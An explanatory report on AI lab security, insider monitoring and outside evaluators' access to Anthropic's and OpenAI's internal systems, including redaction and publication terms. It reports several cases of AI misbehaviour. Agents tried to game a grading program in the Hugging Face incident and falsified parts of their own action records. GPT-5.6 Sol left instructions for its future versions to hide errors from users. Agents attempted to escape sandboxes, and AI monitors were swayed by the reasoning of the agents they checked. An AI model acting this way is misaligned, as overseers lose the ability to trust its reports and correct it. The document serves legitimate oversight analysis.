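ASL-3 included a central log of security events, automated alerts for unusual activity, and honeypots, which are decoy files or systems that no employee has a reason to open. Logging adds almost no time to a task unless an engineer has to explain an alert or move work out of a tool that the company cannot monitor.

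By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to be close to what it calls "eyes on everything". It wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". One purpose is to detect anyone who manipulates a model's training, since requiring approval for weight access and limiting outgoing data might not reveal such manipulation.

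Such records could also help verify public pledges. If the log shows which jobs used a new model and who started them, an evaluator with access to it could check whether Anthropic followed its 14-day rule. But employees who know that a program reads everything may hesitate to open a colleague's worrying results or write down their doubts. That would be understandable at a company like OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over their handling of sensitive information.

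### Theft, rivals and safety research

The safety and commercial interests in protecting model weights mostly coincide. Stolen weights would help a criminal who wants to avoid the developer's safeguards and a competitor who wants the product. Protecting the weights also need not hinder safety researchers much, since they can test the model, and even study its internal activity, inside the secure system.

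Architecture, the internal design of a model, is a harder case. Many current models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of deception. A new design could make models more capable but do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. A researcher who builds monitors needs to know about such a change early, but if she is outside the project's need-to-know group, she may find out only when the model is nearly finished and changing the design would be very expensive.

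The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised this kind of concern inside the company, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Their case shows that one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets was also evidence about whether people could keep control of its models. It does not show that tenting had kept safety staff out, because the researchers evidently knew enough about the possible designs to object. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of laboratories' past dealings with evaluators said the same overlap leads to arguments and redactions in those dealings.

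Most safety researchers are presumably trustworthy, but the security team can fairly answer that an attacker who takes over a researcher's laptop gets everything she can see. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a one in 1,000 chance each year of taking over any given employee's account. If 1,000 employees can read a secret, the chance that attackers take over at least one of their accounts is about 63%. If only 50 can, it is about 5%. Real attacks are not independent of each other, as this calculation assumes, but cutting the number of readers clearly helps. A leak is also harder to undo than a delay, because a company cannot recall a leaked secret, while a researcher who had to wait a week for access can still do the work.

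There is also evidence that laboratories have restricted too little. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some OpenAI employees who raised concerns with its leaders or board got a similar impression. If they were right, commercial pressure does not always favour secrecy, because it encourages laboratories to let engineers share code and move quickly as well as to keep rivals out.

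The security team's argument supports keeping the group of readers small, but it does not settle who should be in it. Adding two safety researchers to a project with 50 engineers would raise the risk in the same example from about 4.9% to 5.1%. If the researchers would work inside the same secure system as the engineers, a laboratory would find it hard to justify excluding them on the grounds of preventing theft.

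Some sensitive information can go to many more people. Anthropic redacts its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to every full-time employee. Any of them can compare the company's security plans with what their own team is doing. Sharing the document this widely makes a leak more likely, a risk Anthropic has evidently accepted for its plans but not for its model weights.

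Anthropic has also tried to measure how much productivity it would lose under much stricter security. It built small prototypes of its main research systems under extreme precautions, including isolation from outside networks, and ran real kinds of work in them. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published the productivity results, which would help outsiders judge whether a laboratory has good reason to reject such measures as too slow.

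## Giving outside evaluators access to internal systems

Outside evaluators ask for much of the information that laboratories keep from many of their own employees. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, and in November OpenAI agreed to four narrower projects. At both companies, the security staff and engineers who had spent the summer restricting access then had to arrange it for outsiders.

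### What technical staff have to provide

Before starting work, an evaluator needs an account and a computer, and security staff have to decide when the account expires and whether the computer may leave the building. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for their pilot review of its monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. Both researchers used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", and were escorted while on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If one employee escorted them on all 16 working days, that took more than three weeks of the employee's time, though the employee could presumably do some other work meanwhile.

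Access to models takes more effort. Engineers have to load a checkpoint, which is a large file, onto enough chips to answer questions, and those chips come out of some team's allocation. An evaluator who wants to know when a model began to misbehave needs several checkpoints from the same training run. She also needs a high rate limit, the cap on how many requests an account may send in a given time, because rare behaviour shows up only after many attempts.

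Transcripts record what an agent did and, often, its written reasoning. Someone who knows where each team stores them has to find and export them, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether any are missing. Internal documents are also hard to follow without knowing the project names and past decisions, so evaluators need hours of explanation from engineers, and the people best able to explain a training run are usually the ones running it.

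METR wants even more access for investigations of serious incidents, The Decoder reports. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR also wants them to be able to search the training data with an AI classifier, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. An even more thorough investigation would include ablation tests, in which engineers remove some of the training data and train a model again to see how its behaviour changes. The retraining could be very expensive.

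TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, who argued that evaluators need training data to establish whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. A model trained for the test may pass it without being any safer.

Evaluators have traditionally had little time for any of this. Reviews before a release have lasted from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and some evaluators had no access until the model was public. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests, correct mistakes and rerun the tests. But a longer review takes more of the laboratory's staff time and may delay the release.

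### The dispute over capacity

In 2024 people in AI safety disagreed about why outsiders were not auditing the laboratories. An Anthropic employee said they knew of no third party that could do this and called the idea a "fabricated option". A critic replied that METR was keen to try, but that in earlier work it had been bound by confidentiality and had not had enough access to evaluate models properly. The critic said Anthropic could give METR models earlier, with better access, and let it publish its findings.

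METR had no official role overseeing the laboratories and said so, but some people already believed that it oversaw all of them and would raise the alarm if it saw anything worrying. One of its staff thought the laboratories' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for work that needed few people, such as reviewing a test protocol or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe its processes.

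The exercises of early 2026 support METR's side of the argument. METR reports that one staff member, with Anthropic's permission, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR also ran a larger pilot with four companies in the spring, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what it could disclose. It designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, whether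 or not they were about to release a model.

Most outside testing had been timed to model releases. OpenAI has supported tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, but these were also done ahead of a particular model's release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. To find such problems, evaluators need access during training and internal use.

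### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested this kind of work under difficult conditions. OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. Under the terms set out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they would answer seven specific questions, mainly about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and repair plans. METR took no payment.

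The researchers expected to spend two days on site, but after they noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, the visit grew to six days over three trips. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third trip, according to The Indian Express. The gaps may not have been deliberate, since OpenAI was still investigating and its understanding kept changing. But if the researchers had stayed only two days, they would have had to base their conclusions on incomplete records.

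OpenAI eventually shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and set unusually high rate limits so that the researchers could analyse them with AI. To read a thousand transcripts in six working days, three people would each have had to finish about 56 a day, or roughly one every nine minutes.

They therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous", because the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents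 had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. An evaluator with every transcript may therefore still need separate system logs to check them against.

The researchers learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand the program grading them rather than to steal the answers. This helps with prevention, because locking up the answers would not have removed the motive. OpenAI used some of the findings in its own report, and the people who examined its data noticed what was missing. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

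Critics objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and confined the investigation to about a week of a two-month episode. Wijk and his colleagues thought it set an excellent precedent, and they were grateful to staff who had answered questions and collected data during an unusually busy period. Both assessments are fair, because the investigation produced a detailed account of the agents, but its terms did not allow it to explain why the company had taken so long to notice them. One critic wanted a neutral body with powers like those of US transport accident investigators, who can investigate without being invited.

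### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. It encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This matters because staff can tell evaluators about things they would not have thought to search for with their own accounts.

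Reports differ about what METR can see. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an early version of a Reuters story, lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture as things Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. A fuller version from CNA lists all three as off limits to METR. If the architecture details are only redacted from reports, METR could study a new architecture and withhold those details from the public. If METR can't see them, it would have to rely on Anthropic to tell it whether a new design hides more of a model's reasoning. Losing access to customer data and legally privileged information would matter much less, since METR can assess most training risks without either.

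METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **First tier.** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which had already tried out this kind of review on an earlier risk report, is now checking what the August one concludes about chemical and biological weapons. Once it has finished, Anthropic may let it see and publish more, according to CNA.
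- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
- **Third tier.** Evaluators have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

The tiers give Anthropic a practical way to start working with an organisation it does not know well. It told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. But this means a new evaluator needs the company's permission to publish findings critical of it. Anthropic introduced Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, and a month later it described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early, with more limited access and publication rights. The term "embedded evaluator" therefore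 covers different levels of access and freedom to publish, depending on the tier.

### OpenAI's four projects

OpenAI divided the work by subject. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. Each was to receive the resources its assessment required. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Mowshowitz and Mother Jones.

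| Assessor | Scope | Duration | Resources | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, training records, approved staff | The public, through two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far; a second assessment of its monitoring is under discussion | Not reported | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Public reporting expected |
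| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough; in 2027, how it uses the results to decide on releases | Into 2027, if the second part goes ahead | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves | Public reporting expected |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct unwanted behaviour | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

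Apollo's project is the most clearly specified. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo has to see what the training rewarded, and for the third it needs records of how OpenAI's own staff used the models.

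While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

OpenAI gives Apollo access only for agreed claims, models and periods. It may also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them.

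METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but its first assessment covers only one RL run. The assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller research run, even a serious one. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR's own proposal for an alignment assessment.

Goodfire's project is harder to call an assessment, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI debug and improve its models. Mowshowitz thought it looked much like contract work, although he welcomed the extra help with interpretability. The project may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

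### The September pledges and the agreements

The first column below contains the terms of Amodei's essay, which bind Anthropic more clearly than OpenAI because Altman did not endorse every detail.

| September terms | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and four assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing access | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; separate projects for the others |
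| Employee-like access to systems | Roughly that of its risk assessment teams, with exclusions | Resources selected for each project |
| Desk, badge and company laptop | Office space and company hardware | Apollo and Goodfire work inside OpenAI; equipment not reported |
| Direct contact with employees | Staff encouraged to share information | Apollo and Transluce limited to approved staff |
| Checks on safety practices and commitments | Included | Some practices, including monitoring if METR's second assessment goes ahead |
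| Reporting incidents | Included | No general role reported |
| Assessing alignment during training | Models included; access to particular runs not reported | Included for selected models and runs |
| Publishing without editorial control | No veto, but narrow redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the published evidence |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is close to what Amodei described. OpenAI's departs most from Altman's own words, since an employee does not normally need a new agreement to look at a different model. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Much of a company's daily reasoning happens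 in such messages, so an evaluator who can search them may find a worry that nobody wrote into a formal document.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the sensitive tools and models most relevant to the safety claims in question.

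A fixed list of materials has advantages. Engineers know exactly which checkpoints to load, and METR can complain if one is missing. Employee-like access is vaguer, and an evaluator with it may spend weeks finding the right records. OpenAI's agreement also gives METR the training transcripts of OpenAI's largest RL run, while it is unclear whether METR has anything equivalent for a particular run at Anthropic. But a fixed list works only for dangers that somebody anticipated, and OpenAI's agents surprised the company repeatedly in 2026.

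Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, and hoped that the pilot would lead to the access Altman had promised. Apollo also called its project a first step towards broader rights. Altman's pledge had no deadline, so OpenAI can describe almost any agreement as progress towards it. If OpenAI set a date for the next phase and listed the systems it would open, others could check that claim.

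### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded programmes like these, but they have given outsiders more limited help. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark, which covered sabotage, covert actions and whether the model recognised it was being tested. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access and tokens. Google and Meta were probably among the four companies in METR's spring pilot, since Tom's Hardware lists both as METR's partners.

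Testing a model this way requires far less from a company than giving outsiders desks and accounts, and it reveals much less about how the company trains its models or what its staff do with them. The White House Accord, which all three companies signed, does not require them to go further.

### How much a small team can check

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of Anthropic's arrangement, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that the team would receive as many documents as an employee does, and that keeping up with them could take most of its time. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about volume is sound, and the researchers at OpenAI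 had run into the same problem.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration gives a rough idea of the team's capacity. It took the equivalent of two and a half people for about 11 weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. Six people each working 46 weeks a year could finish about ten such assessments annually if they did nothing else. That is enough to examine several important questions, but Anthropic trains and changes its models continuously.

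Small teams are good at finding common problems. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's RL environments are faulty, which is close to what Anthropic found in April. An evaluator who checks 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty one. If only one in 1,000 is faulty, her chance falls to about 3%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, she would have to check about 300 and find nothing wrong, and even then a single rare fault could let an agent escape.

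This calculation also assumes that she picks the environments herself from a complete list. If the laboratory picks them, even 300 clean results reveal little about the rest. A small team with access to the full record of jobs and environments can therefore learn more than a much larger team that sees only what the laboratory has selected.

Findings also go out of date quickly. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, while the company was already expanding it, and published their summary on 22 October. Someone has to return and test whether the repairs worked, which leaves less time for new questions.

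More evaluators would help, but few people have the skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditing would avoid relying entirely on governments to have enough technical expertise and staff, but private auditors could easily face the same shortage. Laboratories have also discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If each of the five best-known American laboratories took a team of six under such a rule, the field would need 30 different people. In 2024 METR could plausibly say that access was the tighter limit. Now that Anthropic has granted much of that access, the number of qualified people may matter more.

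## Trade secrets and control over what evaluators publish

Evaluators with access to a laboratory's systems still have to agree with the company on what they may publish. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI said evaluators should control their own findings. In early October, according to Reuters, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, mainly because they feared losing trade secrets.

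### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act covers business and technical information, so both a launch plan and a training method could qualify. A company does not have to register a trade secret, and the protection can last indefinitely. But a rival may lawfully discover the same information independently, and publication usually ends the protection permanently.

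Lawyers have a reason to want confidentiality agreements even with evaluators they trust, because trade secret law requires reasonable measures to protect secrecy. If a laboratory let outsiders read its training code without such an agreement, a court might later decide that it had not tried hard enough to keep the code secret.

Contracts often protect much more than trade secrets. A fact is not a trade secret merely because it would embarrass a company, but a contract can treat everything the company has not published as confidential. A Reuters report carried by The Indian Express describes a contract under which an evaluation firm may not publish confidential information without the laboratory's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses, but the clauses cause more trouble in evaluations because an evaluator's job is to tell the public things it does not already know.

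The table lists the main facts that laboratories guard and why both a rival and the public might want them.

| Guarded fact | Use to a rival | Use as evidence of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Copying a design that makes models more capable or cheaper to run | Whether people can still read a model's reasoning |
| Training methods | Skipping months of failed experiments | Whether training rewarded the model for deceiving its graders |
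| Division of computing power | Learning which kind of training pays off | Whether safety work is keeping up with training |
| Results of unreleased models | Judging how far behind it is and when to launch | Whether dangerous abilities already exist inside the company |
| Unedited reasoning of models | Training its own models on the text | Whether a model planned to break a rule |

In an August account of its security, METR (2026) put architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of company data, above access to unreleased models. The categories determine how METR stores information, not what it may publish. Still, a rival would gain much less from most accounts of an incident than from a new architecture, and the public has a strong interest in knowing about incidents.

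Some secrets have little to do with risk. The data METR saw at Anthropic included the "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to the summary that Mowshowitz reproduces. Those names would be very useful to a rival's recruiters, but the public would lose almost nothing if Anthropic removed them.

### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, about three weeks after Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish without it. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. A week later, CNA reported that the company had become more open in the negotiations.

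Reuters published its first report in the week of 12 October, so public criticism of that report cannot explain a change that had begun by the 8th. Anthropic may already have known that reporters were asking questions, or its lawyers may have started from a standard contract and then negotiated. Nobody has published the drafts that would show what happened.

Anthropic told Reuters that the claim about control did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. Both accounts could be true if the people who spoke to Reuters knew mainly about talks with new evaluators or about earlier drafts.

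OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. If the contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, this practice can give the company much the same control as a right of approval.

OpenAI also did not follow that practice in the pilot review of its monitoring system. METR and Redwood gave the company a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported on 22 October that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the company's redactions. The review took place in July and August, so the parties probably agreed on its terms well before OpenAI described its standard practice to Reuters. The evaluators expected more transparency in future.

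### Keeping evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals

The companies also worried that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors. They discussed having laboratory employees observe embedded teams at work, and preventing anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

A laboratory's observer can stop an evaluator from copying a file and can explain an obscure document. But the observer learns what the evaluator is looking for before she has found it. If she spends three days on the logs of a particular monitor, the team that built the monitor could prepare an explanation before she asks for one. Employees may also say less in front of a colleague, especially about their own manager's decisions. A laboratory could reduce these risks by choosing observers from the security team and forbidding them to discuss the evaluator's questions with the staff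 under review.

A ban on working at two laboratories at once does less harm if it applies to individuals rather than whole organisations. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban now in force presumably allows an organisation to send different people to each company. But nobody could then directly compare the two companies from the inside. If one company checked every RL environment and the other hardly checked any, an evaluator who saw both might notice the difference, but two evaluators who could not share notes might each think that what they saw was normal.

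Accounting firms that audit competing companies separate the teams that work for them, and METR already uses similar barriers. In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) described six levels of information, from public to "internally siloed", which only certain staff can see. The barriers are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through METR's computer systems, but they also limit the damage a dishonest employee could do. Neither these barriers nor a ban that applies only while someone is embedded can erase what she remembers when she moves to a new employer.

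### From draft to public report

The details differ between agreements, but a report usually goes through something like the following steps.

1. **Draft.** The evaluator writes a complete version and gives it to the laboratory, which checks it for errors and secrets. Its comments can go further than that. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI.
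2. **Request.** The laboratory marks the words or figures it wants removed. If it gives a reason for each, the evaluator can propose a smaller change, such as replacing an exact number with a range.
3. **Permitted categories.** The two sides check each request against their agreement. A short list of categories makes this fairly easy. A general right to remove non-public information, which Anthropic had for METR's acceleration assessment, leaves little to check.
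4. **Dispute.** If they still disagree, the agreement determines whose view prevails and whether the evaluator may object in public. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have appointed a neutral person to decide.
5. **Public note.** The published report tells readers that information is missing and, if the agreement allows it, how much the conclusions depend on it.

The public note has to describe the redactions, not just mention that they exist. When a reader asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, who worked on it, listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. In the acceleration assessment, by contrast, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If the public notes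 had mentioned only that redactions existed, the two reports would have looked equally well supported.

The agreements announced in October and November favour evaluators much more than a simple right of approval would. CNA reports Anthropic's terms for METR, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's account of its terms at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of conclusions | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices | Apollo sets out its own methods, conclusions and limitations in two reports |
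| What the company may redact | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Unfavourable findings | Not a reason for redaction, under Amodei's September terms | Not a sufficient reason for redaction |
| Response to a redaction | METR may question it publicly without revealing what is missing | Apollo may explain how it affects the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
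| What employees say | No attestation rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |

METR's right to question a redaction lets it tell the public that Anthropic has redacted too much. Apollo may explain the effect of a redaction, but its published terms do not mention a right to argue that OpenAI should not have made it. In practice, a careful reader might notice little difference, because most people would understand it as a complaint if Apollo wrote that a redaction had removed the only evidence for its main conclusion.

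Both agreements depend heavily on how the company interprets its categories. "Certain model architecture details", a phrase from CNA's early version of the story, could mean a few numbers or everything that determines whether people can read a model's reasoning. Apollo's protection against removing unfavourable findings is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI can nearly always give another reason for removing a confidential fact.

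### Attestation

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally states that it is true (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also told NPR that assessors have a process for obtaining statements about things they learn informally.

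The rule has some advantages. Employees can be wrong about other teams' work, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. An attestation also commits the company to an answer. If OpenAI attested that a monitor had run throughout a training run and a log later showed that it hadn't, the company could not blame one engineer's faulty memory.

But suppose an engineer mentions to Apollo that the monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds a record of it. Asking OpenAI reveals that somebody talked, and since OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, its managers might easily guess who. Apollo can avoid asking only if its access includes the right logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and no log is available, Apollo can publish the refusal but not that the monitor was off.

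METR (2025) handled interviews differently in its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report. It used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and spoken answers from key employees, and tried to mark which conclusions relied on this private evidence. This showed readers where METR was trusting someone's word. If OpenAI allowed it, Apollo could likewise mark conclusions that relied on a remark it believed but could not prove.

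### An invented example: computing power for training

Suppose a laboratory used 100 units of computing power to train last year's model, 80 for pre-training and 20 for RL. This year it used 200 units, split equally. The total doubled, but the amount used for RL grew fivefold, from 20 units to 100.

Suppose also that the laboratory's staff still review 10,000 RL transcripts for each model, and that the number of transcripts grew in proportion to the computing power, from 1 million last year to 5 million this year. If an agent tries to escape its sandbox in one transcript out of 10,000, there were 100 attempts last year and 500 this year. On average, the reviewers would read one attempt each year, missing 99 last year and 499 this year.

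An evaluator could reasonably conclude that review has not kept up with RL. The company could reasonably reply that the equal split is a trade secret, because a rival who learned it could skip the expensive experiments needed to find out how much RL to use.

With full publication, outside experts could check the calculation and might find a mistake. For example, if this year's transcripts are five times as long as last year's, five times the computing power may have produced no more of them, and the evaluator's conclusion would need much more support. But the rival would also learn the split.

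The evaluator could instead publish her conclusion with a note that it depends on figures the company removed. The rival would learn very little, but nobody outside could discover the mistake about transcript length. She would also have to be careful about which other figures she left in. If the report said that the share of transcripts under review had fallen from 1% to 0.2% while the number under review stayed the same, anyone could calculate that the total had grown fivefold. Redactions therefore tend to extend to every figure that would reveal the secret. A range can sometimes prevent this. For example, "RL computing more than tripled" would support much of her argument without disclosing the split.

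A second expert could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the full report and publish only whether she agreed. She might notice the problem with transcript length, and the public would no longer depend on one evaluator's judgement. The company would have to trust one more person with the secret, a small addition if dozens of its engineers already know it.

METR did something similar when Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy of the company's own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. In its review, METR (2026) assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. A second reviewer of an evaluator's report could do the same, but her opinion would be worth less if the laboratory had chosen her or if she hoped for access of her own. For the invented finding, the best choice is probably to publish a range and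 use a second reviewer who has no such ties to the laboratory.

### The companies' case

The strongest argument for letting companies redact evaluators' reports is that it can lead them to show evaluators more. A company that expected every figure to be published would have good reason to share fewer of them. Anthropic gave METR data on training compute, unreleased models and research methods under an agreement that allowed extensive redaction, and it still excluded some particularly sensitive topics from the interviews. If the agreement had allowed less redaction, METR's report might have been more open but covered much less.

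Laboratories also argue that publishing a method can help a reckless rival, as McCandlish did when he defended the redactions in METR's assessment. This is a much weaker reason to hide a safeguard failure that the company has already fixed.

The security of evaluators' own systems is also a concern, and METR has been open about its problems. In March 2026 one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A flaw in the app turned off the login check without warning, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent's API key by asking for it. Such a key lets a program use a model and charges the use to an account. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice sooner because its tests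 normally use large amounts of AI and produce many strange errors, and because the key had no spending limit.

METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the stolen key worked only for public models. The next incident came closer to a laboratory's secrets. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database of unpublished test results, which mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. METR took the service down after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it.

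METR found no sign that the hackers had discovered the flaw, and it believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring. A laboratory could still fairly object that its secrets may be easier to steal from a small nonprofit than from its own computers.

The risk that secrets will leak from evaluators' own computers is a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops and keep the most sensitive files on the premises, as OpenAI did in its monitoring review. It is a much weaker reason to control their reports, because redacting a published report doesn't protect the private copy on an evaluator's server. An evaluator who works entirely on the laboratory's machines could still publish a damaging conclusion without taking any secret data home.

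### Whether dependence on access softens reports

Critics think evaluators will soften their reports even when nobody orders them to. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The laboratories choose which evaluators get access, and an evaluator who loses it loses the information that makes her work valuable. In September, more than 200 researchers signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, among other minimum conditions.

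The best evidence for this criticism comes from METR and Redwood, who said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by its findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had not removed anything important to their conclusions. Still, readers cannot know how much more critical the report would have been if METR and Redwood had not worried about being invited back.

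That worry is partly about the public interest, because the public would learn less about the next accident if a harsh report persuaded every laboratory to refuse outside investigators. But the same reasoning would apply to every later report, so an evaluator who follows it may never publish a blunt one.

Money can also make an assessor dependent on a laboratory. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor that might receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

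Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that in a truly independent investigation the company would not have the final say on much of what outsiders examine, or set different terms for each assessor. Separate terms weaken evaluators' bargaining position, because if one organisation insists on the right to disclose redactions, the laboratory can offer the work to another that does not.

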